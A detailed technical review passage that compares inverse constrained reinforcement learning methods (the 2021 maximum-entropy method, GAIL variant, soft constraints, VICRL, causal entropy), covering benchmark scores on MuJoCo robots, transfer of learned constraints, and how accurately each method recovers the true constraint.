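The 2021 method and the GAIL variant both matched the expert in training, while the binary classifier lagged behind. The GAIL variant doesn't use the maximum entropy derivation, the importance weights or the Lagrangian policy step, so the results on these tasks are no evidence that imitating an expert requires them. Anwar and colleagues present the results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so small differences between the two methods are hard to judge.

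The earlier version of the paper had no such baselines, but it tested more small worlds, with three seeds each. In the two-bridge world, the simulator multiplies the reward by 20 just beyond the lower bridge, which gives the agent a strong incentive to take the forbidden route. One demonstration was again enough to reach the expert's performance. A world with three bridges tested whether the method could learn two prohibitions together. The agent starts in the top-left or bottom-left corner, and the expert always takes the middle bridge. With two demonstrations, reward rose during training and violations fell.

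Anwar and colleagues also varied the budget α in the two-bridge world, where they normally set it to 0.01. Performance dropped at larger budgets, and at α = 1 the agent earned no meaningful reward. If the cost of a trajectory is one minus the product of the network's outputs, it can never exceed 1, so a budget of 1 removes the constraint. The experiment confirms that the policy step needs a tight budget, but it didn't include the budget of zero used in the final settings.

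### Transferring Ant's constraint

Many constraints apply to every agent in an environment, as a speed limit applies to all vehicles. A constraint learned from one robot could then remove the need to collect demonstrations from another. To test this, Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from Ant's demonstrations, fixed the network's weights, and used the network as the cost function while training two other robots, with five seeds for each.

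The first was Point, a simple robot that moves on a plane. It has a different body from Ant and a different task, which is to travel around a circle of radius 10. If d is its distance from the centre and dx and dy are its movements in one step, the reward for going counterclockwise is

(x·dy − y·dx) / (1 + |d − 10|).

The numerator is positive for counterclockwise motion, and the denominator reduces the reward as the robot strays from the circle. The published formula has dx in both terms, which must be a misprint, and its signs suggest clockwise motion, but the direction makes no difference because the forbidden region is symmetric. The line at x = −3 cuts off about 40 percent of the circle, so an agent that completed laps while ignoring the constraint would violate it on every lap.

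The second was an Ant with two disabled legs, whose motors produced no torque. *f-IRL* (2020) had already used an Ant with two disabled legs to test whether learned rewards transfer. That robot learned to prop itself on the useless legs and crawl, a very different gait from a healthy Ant's. A constraint network that takes joint positions as input would therefore receive unfamiliar inputs, even when the robot was in a safe location. Later papers also examine whether a learned constraint depends on the dynamics of the robot that supplied the demonstrations.

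Only the 2021 method's constraint let the new robots reach the expert's level of reward. With the two baselines' constraints, the robots had no violations but earned less reward than an agent trained without a constraint. A violation count means little without the reward, since an agent that stands still also has no violations. The baselines' constraints had apparently ruled out safe behaviour that the new robots needed. Later work attributes this failure to how a classifier is trained.

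The GAIL variant failed on transfer even though it had done well in training. On Ant, its policy could match the expert even if the network also forbade many safe places, as long as the expert never went there. Point's circular path takes it to places that a running Ant may never have visited, so these errors begin to affect its performance.

An earlier transfer experiment gives reason for caution about the 2021 method too. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from HalfCheetah, with a wall 5 units in front of the start, and applied it to a two-legged robot called Walker2d. They observed no violations at any point in training, and explained that the network usually also forbids state-action pairs close to the truly forbidden ones. This margin could be useful around a wall, but it means the learned constraint was stricter than the true one.

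### A repetition with ten seeds

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated both transfers from Ant with ten seeds. Its own method did slightly better than the 2021 method on both robots, and both methods did far better than the GAIL variant and a variational method from the 2022 benchmark. This supports the original ranking, and it comes from a separate team that had no reason to favour the 2021 method, since it was proposing a competing one.

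In 2021, the GAIL variant's constraint prevented every violation but reduced reward. In the repetition, however, the variant had much lower reward and also many more violations than the two leading methods. The repetition measures violations as a share of time steps instead of a count per rollout, but zero violations would be zero on either measure. Differences in implementation or training are more likely causes.

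The 2025 journal version of the same paper offers a possible explanation in its discussion of a grid world, where the GAIL variant also violated the constraint often. The variant's classifier may fail to generalize from observed violations to state-action pairs it has not seen. If so, the network could be too strict about unfamiliar pairs in one experiment and too lenient in another. The GAIL variant's constraint transferred poorly in both studies, but the results don't establish which of these errors to expect.

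### How demanding the tests were

Ant's state and action together have 121 dimensions, but the true constraint is a threshold on just one of them. The task does test learning in high dimensions, because the network has to find the relevant coordinate among many irrelevant ones, but it then needs to learn only one cutoff. The experiments do not show whether the method could learn a constraint that combines several quantities, such as a safe distance that grows with speed.

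Point has no legs, so it cannot supply most of Ant's inputs. For the transfer to Point, Anwar and colleagues therefore used a network that received only x and y. This was sensible, but it meant that a person had already decided that the constraint concerned location, so the network did not have to learn this. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) reports that recovering the true constraint is hard to guarantee in theory but possible in practice when the learner searches a sufficiently restricted class of functions. Allowing only x and y as inputs restricts the class strongly. For a new robot whose constraint is unknown, someone would have to guess which inputs to keep, and leaving out speed would make a speed limit impossible to learn.

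Neither measure shows whether the network placed the line at x = −3. An expert HalfCheetah starts near zero and runs away from the line, so it hardly visits positions between −3 and 0. A network with its cutoff at −1 would fit the demonstrations about as well and barely reduce the policy's reward. The designers knew where the line was, so they could have detected such an error by comparing ζ with the true constraint at a range of positions.

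Point is a better check because its task can bring it close to the line from the safe side, but it may be only slightly better. In the 2023 repetition, the plotted rewards for Point stay below 200. If that experiment kept the 2021 formula, each unit of travel along the circle earned 10, so a reward of 200 takes 20 units of travel. The safe part of the circle is about 38 units long. An agent could therefore have earned all its reward without approaching the line, and a cutoff that was wrong by a unit or two might not have affected its score.

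The way the experts were trained also makes the learner's task easier. In every environment, the expert and the learner optimize the same known reward in the same simulator, and no demonstration contains a careless action. The experiments therefore leave out the difficulties of real demonstrations, such as a human driver who sometimes speeds or a reward that omits something the driver cares about. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later tested the method on a wider set of tasks.

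Constraints in this field have remained simple. The 2025 journal version notes that most benchmarks still use limits on location, and calls for constraints that involve several objects or particular sequences of events. Zhang and colleagues still use simple state constraints in 2026, though some now limit speed. For example, their Ant may not move forwards faster than 0.5.

The 2021 experiments also tested transfer only in simulation, where both robots follow the same idealized physics. *ILCL* (2025) learned a constraint on stable contact in simulation and applied it to a real robot arm that inserts a peg into a shallow hole. The arm reproduced the constrained behaviour in new physical set-ups. That study used a different method, which learns logical rules about the order of events, and its real-world test was qualitative, so it reports no success rate to compare with the simulated results.

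## 2022–2023: New objectives and regularizers for the constraint network

The 2021 constraint step handles only hard constraints, learns a single value of ζ for each state-action pair, and uses a gradient formula that is exact only in deterministic environments. Methods from 2022 and 2023 relaxed these assumptions one at a time. They still alternated between a policy step and a constraint step, but changed the constraint network's objective and the regularizer that keeps it from forbidding too much.

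### Soft constraints with a positive budget

When actions don't always have their intended effect, even a careful expert sometimes violates a constraint, so a rule that allows no violations cannot explain the demonstrations. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) therefore learns constraints on expected total cost. The network outputs the cost c = 1 − ζ, and a policy π satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost J_c(π) is at most a positive budget α. Doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the same policies allowed, so the method fixes the budget in advance and learns only the cost.

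The algorithm keeps a list Π of every policy it has trained and repeats two steps:

1. Policy step: find the policy with the highest reward J(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ α, and add it to Π.
2. Constraint step: choose c to maximize the smallest J_c(π) of any policy in Π, subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ α, where π_E is the expert's policy.

The constraint step adjusts the cost function to try to make every earlier policy exceed the budget while keeping the expert within it. The requirement on the expert also determines the overall level of cost, which the 2021 likelihood does not.

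In the three-route world from earlier, the fast, middle and slow routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the expert always takes the middle one, and the budget is 0.5. All costs start at zero and can rise to at most 1.

| Round | New policy | Its reward | Costs afterwards (fast, middle, slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always fast | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Half fast, half middle | 1.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | Half fast, half slow | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
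| 4 | Always middle | 1 | No change needed |

In round 3, always taking the middle route would have earned the same reward, so the search could have ended there. Either way, the learner finds the expert's behaviour, but it must give the harmless middle route a cost of 0.5, because otherwise a policy could use the rest of its budget on the fast route.

The method works better for an expert with a soft constraint. Suppose the fast route has a true cost of 1, the other routes have a cost of 0, and the expert uses the whole budget by taking the fast route half the time and the middle route otherwise. After round 1, the method can assign the fast route a cost of 1 only if it assigns the middle route a cost of 0, since any higher cost would put the expert over the budget. Round 2 then reproduces the expert's behavior with the correct costs. A hard-constraint method such as Scobee and Sastry's would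 have to conclude that the fast route is allowed, since the expert takes it.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's. They assume that rewards are not negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy has the same expected reward as the expert's. Since the expert always stays within the budget, any different policy that the policy step prefers must earn more than the expert. Now consider the cost function

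ĉ(s,a) = α r(s,a) / J(π_E).

This cost function gives the expert a total cost of exactly α and gives any policy that earns more reward a total cost above α. So until the search finds the expert's policy, at least one cost function rules out every policy in Π, and the next round must produce a new policy. With finitely many policies, the search must end, and it can end only at the expert's policy.

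The proof guarantees that the method recovers the expert's behaviour, but not that it recovers the true constraint. The cost function ĉ is a rescaled reward, so the constraint only forbids earning more reward than the expert did. Such a rule fits any demonstrations and gives no information about what is dangerous.

The assumption of a unique reward is also harder to satisfy than it seems. If some policies earn more than the expert and others earn less, a random mixture of them can earn the same as the expert, as in round 3. Gaurav and colleagues argue that the number of policies is finite in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision. This makes exact ties less likely but does not eliminate near ties.

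### The practical version

Maximizing the smallest cost in a growing list is difficult, so the implementation maximizes the average cost of a mixture of the earlier policies, π_mix. It also replaces the strict condition on the expert with a penalty. The network minimizes

−J_c(π_mix) + 15 · max(0, J_c(π_E) − α),

where the learner estimates J_c(π_E) from the demonstrations. Gaurav and colleagues chose the weight of 15 after finding 1.5 too weak. While the expert is under budget, only the first term has an effect, and it raises the cost wherever the earlier policies went, even in places the expert also visits. Once the expert is over budget, the second term lowers the cost on the expert's data with 15 times the weight. The expert's estimated cost therefore tends to settle near the budget.

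The convergence proof no longer applies. If two earlier policies have costs of 0.5 and 3 and the budget is 1, their average cost is well over budget even though the first policy is still allowed. Raising the second cost alone could improve the loss further.

The method gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's, to reduce the conflict where the expert and the earlier policies overlap. It trains a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common each state-action pair is in the demonstrations. A pair counts as unlike the expert's if its negative log-density is more than one standard deviation above the expert's mean, and each trajectory's weight is its share of such pairs. The weighting made only a minor difference in tests. The list of earlier policies mattered more on one of the two 7-by-7 grids, where training against only the latest policy tended to diverge or cycle.

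Choosing the budget is harder than the theory suggests. Gaurav and colleagues set it to 0.99 on the grids to keep policies out of cells with a cost of 1, but the budget limits only the average cost, so a policy could still enter one such cell in 99 episodes out of 100. When they raised the budget to 2.99 and 5.99, the network assigned high costs to more of the grid and its error increased, because a larger budget lets the network assign more cost before the expert penalty in the loss begins.

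The method doesn't need a formula for the probability of a trajectory, so random transitions cause no problem in principle. On one grid, the mean squared error of the learned cost was 0.08 when no moves were random, 0.02 when 10 percent of moves went in a random direction, and 0.08 again at 50 percent. Gaurav and colleagues explain that a little randomness makes the agent visit more states, while too much makes the demonstrations noisy.

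They also applied the method to about 100 recorded trajectories of cars on German highways, using only a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead as inputs to the network. At 40 metres per second, the learned constraint required a distance of roughly 125 to 150 metres, compared with 160 to 180 for the 2021 method. The drivers' true constraint is unknown, but the 2021 method also gave high costs to more of the situations in which people had driven, which suggests that it describes that constraint less accurately.

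### A distribution over ζ

The 2021 network can output 0.5 for a pair because the evidence is mixed or because there is hardly any evidence, and the number does not distinguish the two. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a variational method, VICRL, that learns a probability distribution over ζ at each state-action pair. It uses the Beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to

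ζ^(u−1) · (1 − ζ)^(v−1).

A smooth function turns the network's two outputs into positive values of u and v. The distribution's mean is u/(u + v), and for a given mean, a larger u + v makes the distribution narrower.

In Bayesian terms, the learner starts with a prior p(ζ), its belief before seeing any data, and wants the posterior, its belief afterwards. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for a robot. VICRL instead fits an approximation q by maximizing the evidence lower bound,

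E_q[log P(D|ζ)] − KL(q‖p).

The first term is the 2021 log-likelihood of the demonstrations D, averaged over values of ζ drawn from q. The second term replaces the 2021 regularizer with a penalty for moving q away from the prior. The bound equals log P(D) minus the KL divergence of q from the true posterior, and log P(D) does not depend on q. Maximizing the bound therefore brings q as close to the posterior as the form of q allows.

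If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters u₀ and v₀, the penalty for one state-action pair is

KL = log[Γ(u+v) Γ(u₀) Γ(v₀) / (Γ(u₀+v₀) Γ(u) Γ(v))] + (u−u₀)[ψ(u) − ψ(u+v)] + (v−v₀)[ψ(v) − ψ(u+v)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and ψ is the derivative of log Γ. When v = v₀ = 1, the formula simplifies to log(u/u₀) + u₀/u − 1.

A small case shows how the prior moves an output. Suppose the expert and the policy supply equal numbers of trajectories, and let g be the expert's visits to a pair minus the policy's. With the rollouts fixed, the pair contributes g log ζ to the constraint step's objective. If the KL penalty counts once, the best q is again a Beta distribution, with parameters u₀ + g and v₀. The visits simply add to or subtract from the prior's first parameter. For a prior with u₀ = 9 and v₀ = 1, this gives:

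| Expert's visits minus policy's | New u and v | Mean of ζ | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 15, 1 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| −6 | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| −8 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 5.80 |

If the policy visits a pair six times and the expert never does, ζ settles at a mean of 0.75. This prior can stop ζ from falling on such a pair, while the 2021 regularizer could only slow the fall. A harmless slow route that the policy takes occasionally could therefore stay mostly allowed. At nine or more policy visits, the likelihood outweighs the prior and ζ falls towards zero.

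The published approximation sums the KL penalty over the state-action pairs in the data, so a pair that appears repeatedly is penalized each time. If each of the six visits added its own penalty, q would have parameters 8 and 1 and a mean of 0.89, and sixty visits would give the same result. In a true posterior, the data gradually outweigh the prior. Here the prior's weight can grow with the data, so the width of q is not a reliable measure of how much evidence the learner has.

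In the policy step, VICRL samples ζ and uses 1 − ζ as the cost. PPO-Lagrangian limits the expected cost, which depends only on the mean of ζ. For example, Beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give an expected cost of 0.1, although the second is much narrower. The benchmark attributes the cautious policies it observed to the need to satisfy all the sampled constraints, but a limit on expected cost doesn't impose that requirement. Making the policy more careful where the network is unsure would require a pessimistic cost, such as one based on a low quantile of ζ.

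### Causal entropy for random environments

VICRL keeps the 2021 likelihood, which overvalues risky actions because it treats lucky outcomes as the agent's choices. An appendix to the 2025 journal version of *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a second distortion. The entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the transitions plus the entropy of the agent's choices, so an agent that maximizes the total favours actions with unpredictable results. Suppose two actions have equal reward, but the first leads to a single state and the second to any of four states with equal probability. Trajectory entropy is highest when the agent takes the second action 80 percent of the time, but an expert with no preference takes it only half the time. A learner using the plain model therefore infers that the expert is avoiding the second action, and the constraint step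 mistakenly lowers ζ on it.

*Reward Advancement* (2019) defines causal entropy as the uncertainty in the actions alone, given the states and actions that came before them. In an MDP, this is the sum over time steps of the entropy of aₜ given sₜ. In the example, it is highest at 50 percent. McPherson and colleagues had already used causal entropy on small grids. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to continuous spaces with a new objective.

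The method describes behaviour by a list of features φ(s,a), each between 0 and 1. It looks for the policy with the most reward and causal entropy whose expected feature totals match the expert's. Each feature has its own multiplier in a list λ, and the cost is the weighted sum λ·φ(s,a). The optimal policy under given multipliers is

π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]),

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

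V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s,a)).

This is McPherson and colleagues' recursion with a cost subtracted from the reward, so it too values gambles at their average. For robots, PPO approximates this policy. The algorithm then updates each multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(policy's feature total − expert's feature total)).

This update replaces the budget in the usual Lagrangian update with the expert's total. Under the 2021 settings λ could only rise, but here it stops rising once the policy's total for a feature is no higher than the expert's. The constraint step and the policy step also use the same cost, λ·φ, unlike in the 2021 method.

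A neural network can supply the features. In the paper, this network first trains as an autoencoder, learning to compress and reconstruct state-action pairs. It then trains along with λ to raise the feature values on the policy's data and lower them on the expert's. The convergence proof covers only small discrete environments. It also treats the features as fixed, so it does not apply when a network learns them.

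The journal version states the matching condition in both directions, but its multipliers cannot be negative, so the algorithm penalizes only features that the policy shows too often. This makes sense for a constraint, since a negative multiplier would reward the policy for imitating the expert. The budget in the published Lagrangian has the wrong sign, so a larger budget would make the constraint stricter. The error did not affect the experiments because they all set the budget to zero.

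In a gridworld with random transitions, the new method's performance declined only slightly as the randomness increased, while the 2021 method and VICRL got clearly worse. The test does not show that causal entropy was the reason. The 2021 method also uses PPO, which already optimizes expected return over random outcomes and whose optional entropy bonus is already causal. The two methods also differ in their cost functions, multipliers and network pretraining. The paper's ablations vary the entropy weight and the pretraining, but none replaces causal entropy with ordinary entropy while keeping everything else the same.

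### What each regularizer penalizes

The methods protect different parts of the state space from a false prohibition:

| Method | What it penalizes | Pairs only the policy visits | Pairs the expert visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | The amount forbidden in all visited places | ζ falls more slowly | ζ rises towards 1 |
| VICRL | Distance from a prior | ζ can settle between the prior and 0 | ζ stays near the prior unless visits differ |
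| Gaurav and colleagues | The expert's cost above a budget | No protection | Protection begins at the budget |
| Causal entropy method | Predictable behaviour by the policy | No direct protection | Cost falls if the expert visits more often |

A prior can favour either permission or prohibition, so the designer has to choose it carefully. Even the permissive prior in the earlier calculation leaves ζ at 0.90 where the expert and the policy go equally often. This adds up to a total cost of 100 over 1,000 such steps, although the data contain no evidence of a constraint. The 2021 regularizer would raise ζ there, because it always favours permission.

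Gaurav and colleagues' condition covers only the expert's data, as does the L2 penalty used in later work. If an earlier policy visited a safe place that the expert never did, the loss would not stop the cost there from rising to 1. Even so, Gaurav and colleagues report sharp constraints without penalizing how much is forbidden, and a lower error than the 2021 method on both grids. One likely reason is that each policy in the list has been trained until it earns high reward, so it seldom visits places that are safe but earn less.

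The entropy weight, 1/β, affects the learned constraint by changing which places the policy visits. If the expert uses two equally good routes, a policy without an entropy bonus may use only one, and the constraint step will then raise the cost of the route it uses, even though that route is safe. Any positive entropy weight makes the optimal policy use both, but too large a weight makes it take worse routes as well. In the three-route world, once the fast route is no longer available, the policy takes the slow one 27 percent of the time at a weight of 1 and about once in 22,000 episodes at a weight of 0.1. In the paper's tests on HalfCheetah, reward was highest at a weight of 0.0001, slightly lower at 0.00001, and about 40 percent lower at 0.01.

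The benchmark paper compares learned and true constraints directly on four 7-by-7 grid maps. The policies trained with VICRL and with the paper's version of the 2021 method matched the expert's well, but in most settings the learned constraints covered more cells than the true ones. The paper concludes that both regularizers had only a limited effect.

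## 2022–2023: Results on a shared MuJoCo benchmark

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues tested their method on robots they had adapted themselves, and later teams built their own tasks, which made the methods hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supplied five robot tasks with ready-made demonstrations and ran four methods on them under the same settings. These were MECL, which is its implementation of the 2021 method, VICRL, and the two baselines from 2021, the GAIL variant and the binary classifier. MECL did much worse than the 2021 curves suggest. Gaurav and colleagues also got poor results from the 2021 method when they measured the learned constraint itself.

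### Five tasks and two measures

All five tasks run in MuJoCo, and each forbids a region along one axis:

| Task | Forbidden region | State and action dimensions | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | x below −3 | 18, 6 | 1,000 |
| Ant | x below −3 | 113, 8 | 500 |
| Pendulum | x below −0.015 | 4, 1 | 100 |
| Walker | x below −3 | 18, 6 | 500 |
| Swimmer | x above 0.5 | 10, 2 | 500 |

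HalfCheetah and Ant come from the 2021 experiments. Walker has two legs, and Swimmer is a chain of three segments. Swimmer moves forwards more easily than backwards, so its forbidden region lies ahead of it. In Pendulum, a cart balances a pole and receives a reward of 0.1 per step at x = 0 or to the right. The reward rises to 1 per step at x = −0.01, so the best place to balance is a strip 0.005 wide, just short of the forbidden region.

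The thresholds came from trial and error. An agent trained with ordinary PPO had to violate the constraint, and a PPO-Lagrangian agent given the constraint had to be able to satisfy it. If ordinary PPO didn't violate the constraint, the demonstrations would contain no evidence of it. The same issue arises in the newer MuJoCo tasks that Zhang and colleagues use. In two of them, the reward includes the forward speed that the constraint limits, so a policy that improves its reward tends to reach the limit. In others, the reward affects the limited quantity only through the robot's mechanics, and a change in the robot's actions may take several steps to affect that quantity.

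The PPO-Lagrangian agents that knew the true constraint also served as experts, and the demonstrations include only their runs without violations. These experts may not have earned as much reward as possible, and on some of the easier tasks the learned policies earned more than they did. This weakens the method's central inference, which attributes an expert's lost reward to a constraint, because a robot that runs slowly due to poor training looks the same as one that obeys a speed limit.

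The benchmark scores each policy by its feasible reward, which is the reward it collects before its first violation, and by its violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one violation. The GAIL variant's feasible reward of 0.85 on Pendulum, where it violated the constraint in every episode, fits only this definition, although some captions describe feasible reward as the reward from episodes without violations. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, also counts reward only up to the first violation in its 2024 re-run of MECL and the GAIL variant, which showed high variance.

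### The scores

Each cell gives the mean feasible reward over five seeds, followed by the violation rate.

| Task | MECL | GAIL variant | Binary classifier | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,025; 40% | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,806; 0% |
| Ant | 8,546; 0% | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% | 13,670; 2% |
| Pendulum | 1.02; 73% | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 6.64; 39% |
| Walker | 127; 19% | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 93; 7% |
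| Swimmer | 64; 88% | 578; 42% | 142; 84% | 191; 59% |

VICRL achieved the highest reward on three tasks, MECL on Walker, and the GAIL variant on Swimmer. The binary classifier, which had lagged far behind in 2021, achieved higher reward than MECL on Ant, Pendulum and Swimmer without violating the constraint more often.

Walker's episode ends when the robot falls, so a robot that can hardly walk never gets as far as x = −3. This may be why the GAIL variant, which earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward, had no violations on Walker. On Ant, MECL also had no violations but earned only 63 percent of VICRL's reward. MECL's constraint may have ruled out safe places, or its policy may have trained badly, but the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

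All four methods did badly on Pendulum. An agent that balanced the pole at x = 0 for all 100 steps would earn 10 without going near the forbidden region, but no method averaged more than 6.64.

The rankings are also less certain than they appear from the means. MECL's reward on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 1,365, almost half its mean. On Walker, MECL beat VICRL by 33 points, but the standard deviations were 52 and 94, so with five seeds the gap is smaller than its standard error. The paper still marks this difference as statistically significant. Its test compares episodes from two trained agents, one seed at a time, and averages the p-values. Such a test can show that two particular agents differ, but not that one method would usually beat the other after retraining.

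The spreads reported for the violation rates are close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability p, so they probably do not measure variation between seeds. MECL's 40 percent violation rate on HalfCheetah could therefore mean that every trained agent violated the constraint in some episodes, or that two of the five violated it in all of them.

The benchmark also includes highway tasks built from recorded German traffic, where MECL violated a speed limit of 40 metres per second in 31 percent of episodes and a minimum distance of 20 metres in 41 percent.

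### Violating demonstrations and noisy dynamics

To imitate the mistakes of real demonstrators, the benchmark has the expert take random actions during recording, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations contain forbidden state-action pairs. As this share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less feasible reward. Performance fell most for the GAIL variant and the binary classifier. MECL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped substantially at 80 percent.

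Some of this decline is unavoidable for a method that tries to match its data. A policy that reproduced the demonstrations perfectly would enter the forbidden region in 20, 50 or 80 percent of episodes. The evidence for a constraint also weakens, as the three-route world illustrates. Suppose ζ is 1 on the middle route and 0 on the slow one, and some demonstrations take the forbidden fast route. If 20 percent take it, the likelihood is highest when ζ on the fast route is 0.09, which still strongly discourages it. At 50 percent, that value rises to 0.37. With the slow route excluded, an agent unaware of any constraint would take the fast route 73 percent of the time, so at 80 percent the demonstrations give no reason to think it is forbidden.

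The robot test is slightly less severe than this example, because a trajectory counts as violating even if only one of its 1,000 steps is forbidden. Random actions also reduce the expert's reward, so the test mixes constraint violations with lack of skill. A fairer test of constraint violations would use a skilled expert who sometimes deliberately violates the constraint.

In a separate test, the benchmark adds Gaussian noise to the robot's state after every step. The methods generally still worked with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.01 but not with 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced the violation rates of MECL and the binary classifier, which the paper attributes to stricter learned constraints. Gaurav and colleagues similarly found the lowest constraint error on a slightly random grid, but they measured error by comparing the learned constraint with the true one. A lower violation rate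 could mean only that the learned constraint forbids more than it should.

The noise test also reveals little about the likelihood's main weakness in random environments, which is that it overvalues risky actions. The added noise has the same distribution whatever the robot does, so the expert seldom has a risky action to avoid.

### Good policies with wrong constraints

For the robot tasks, the benchmark evaluates a learned constraint by the policy it produces. Its four grid maps allow a direct comparison with the true constraint. On these maps, MECL and VICRL mostly forbade too much, even though their policies matched the expert's. The binary classifier also learned a wrong constraint but produced a good policy. The grid tests use policy iteration, which computes a policy from the known rules of the environment, instead of PPO, so poor neural policy training can't explain the errors.

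A policy can match the expert's even when the learned constraint is wrong. The expert's policy is the best of those that avoid the truly forbidden cells. If a learner also forbids cells that the expert never enters, it rules out some other policies but not the expert's, which remains the best. An agent trained under this larger constraint can earn the expert's full reward with no violations.

The number of such constraints can be huge. Suppose an expert crosses a 7-by-7 grid from corner to corner without diagonal moves, always along the same path of 13 cells, and that five other cells are truly forbidden. That leaves 31 safe cells off the path. The learner could forbid any combination of them without changing the best policy, which gives 2³¹, or about two billion, constraints with a perfect score, only one of which is correct.

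A constraint that omits a dangerous cell in a remote corner can score just as well, until a new task sends an agent there.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may fail to match the expert even under the correct constraint, because Lagrangian training is sensitive to the starting value and learning rate of λ. MECL's violations on HalfCheetah could therefore come from the constraint step, the policy step or both.

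### Measuring the learned constraint on Ant and HalfCheetah

Gaurav and colleagues compared learned and true constraints on the two robots from 2021, using five seeds. They moved the edge of the forbidden region from x = −3 to x = −1, closer to where the robots start, and gave the constraint network only the robot's x-position. They measured constraint error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs at 101 positions from x = −5 to x = 5. The true cost is 1 in the forbidden region and 0 elsewhere.

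They also compared where the policy and the expert spent their time, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Ant: constraint error | Ant: difference in visits | HalfCheetah: constraint error | HalfCheetah: difference in visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 0.41 | 9.5 | 0.35 | 7.5 |
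| GAIL variant | 0.17 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 14.4 |
| Soft-constraint method | 0.07 | 6.8 | 0.05 | 10.2 |

If a network's boundary is sharp but in the wrong place, every 0.1 units of displacement adds about 0.01 to the error. The soft-constraint method's errors of 0.07 and 0.05 are thus equivalent to misplacing the boundary by about 0.7 and 0.5 units. The 2021 method's errors on both robots were above 0.25, which is the error of a network that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere.

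Gaurav and colleagues conclude that the 2021 method completely failed to recover a reasonable constraint on Ant. It may have learned a network that forbids nothing. Such a network would be wrong at 40 or 41 of the 101 positions, depending on whether x = −1 itself counts as forbidden, giving an error of 0.40 or 0.41. The 2021 method's error was 0.41, with almost no variation between seeds. Other wrong constraints could produce the same error, but if the network did forbid nothing, the failure was the opposite of the one on the grid maps, where the learned constraints were mostly too large.

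The HalfCheetah results show directly that a policy can do well under a poor constraint. The 2021 method had the largest constraint error of the three, yet its policy matched the expert's visits best. The gap in constraint error is much larger than variation between seeds can easily explain, but the ranking on visits is uncertain because the difference from the expert's visits varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 5.0 for the 2021 method and 7.5 for the soft-constraint method).

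Gaurav and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the policies. The 2021 method's policy spent less time at or behind the starting point and more time far ahead of it, which suits a robot that should run forwards. They expect their own, more accurate constraint to produce a better match with a better policy step.

The constraint error is also imperfect because it gives every position the same weight. Suppose a network forbids only the strip from x = −2 to x = −1 and allows everything beyond it. A HalfCheetah that starts near zero cannot get past the strip without entering it, so the strip works as well as the full constraint. But the network is wrong at 30 positions, which gives an error of about 0.30. This error is harmless in the original task but serious for a robot that starts at x = −4. A high constraint error therefore does not necessarily mean that the original policy is unsafe, but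 it is a reason not to reuse the constraint elsewhere.

The 2021 method also did badly on two cart-and-pole tasks. In one, the cart has to stay to the right of x = 0.2. In the other, where the constraint depends on the action, the cart may not move right when beyond x = 1 or left when beyond x = −1. The 2021 method's constraint errors were 0.21 and 0.27, compared with 0.02 and 0.08 for the soft-constraint method. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the 2021 method may suit only simple constraints with a single condition, or may need careful tuning for each constraint.

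### Comparing the re-tests with the 2021 curves

In 2021, the learning curves of Anwar and colleagues' method reached the expert's level on both HalfCheetah and Ant. The later results do not directly contradict this, because the experiments differed in many ways. These are the main differences between the original and Gaurav and colleagues' version:

| Setting | 2021 experiments | Gaurav and colleagues |
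|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region | x below −3 | x below −1 |
| Input to the constraint network | State and action | Position along one axis |
| Hidden units | 20 (HalfCheetah); 40, 40 (Ant) | 64, 64 |
| Constraint learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Maximum constraint updates per policy step | 10 | 5 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 (HalfCheetah); 0.1 (Ant) | 0.1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.1 (HalfCheetah); 1 (Ant) | 0.01 |
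| Entropy weight | 0 | 0.01 |
| Demonstrations | 10 (HalfCheetah); 45 (Ant) | 50 |
| Main measures | Reward and violations | Constraint error and difference in visits |

Some of these changes should make learning easier. With position as the only input, the network no longer has to find the relevant coordinate among more than a hundred others. The network is also large enough to represent the true constraint, since its error rounded to zero when Gaurav and colleagues trained it directly on that constraint.

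The learning rates are a more likely cause. The constraint network's learning rate was a twentieth of its original value, and λ's was a tenth of its original value on HalfCheetah and a hundredth on Ant. Gaurav and colleagues chose common values where they could to keep the comparison fair, and acknowledge that the 2021 method may have needed more tuning on some tasks. Its results with these shared settings may be far from its best.

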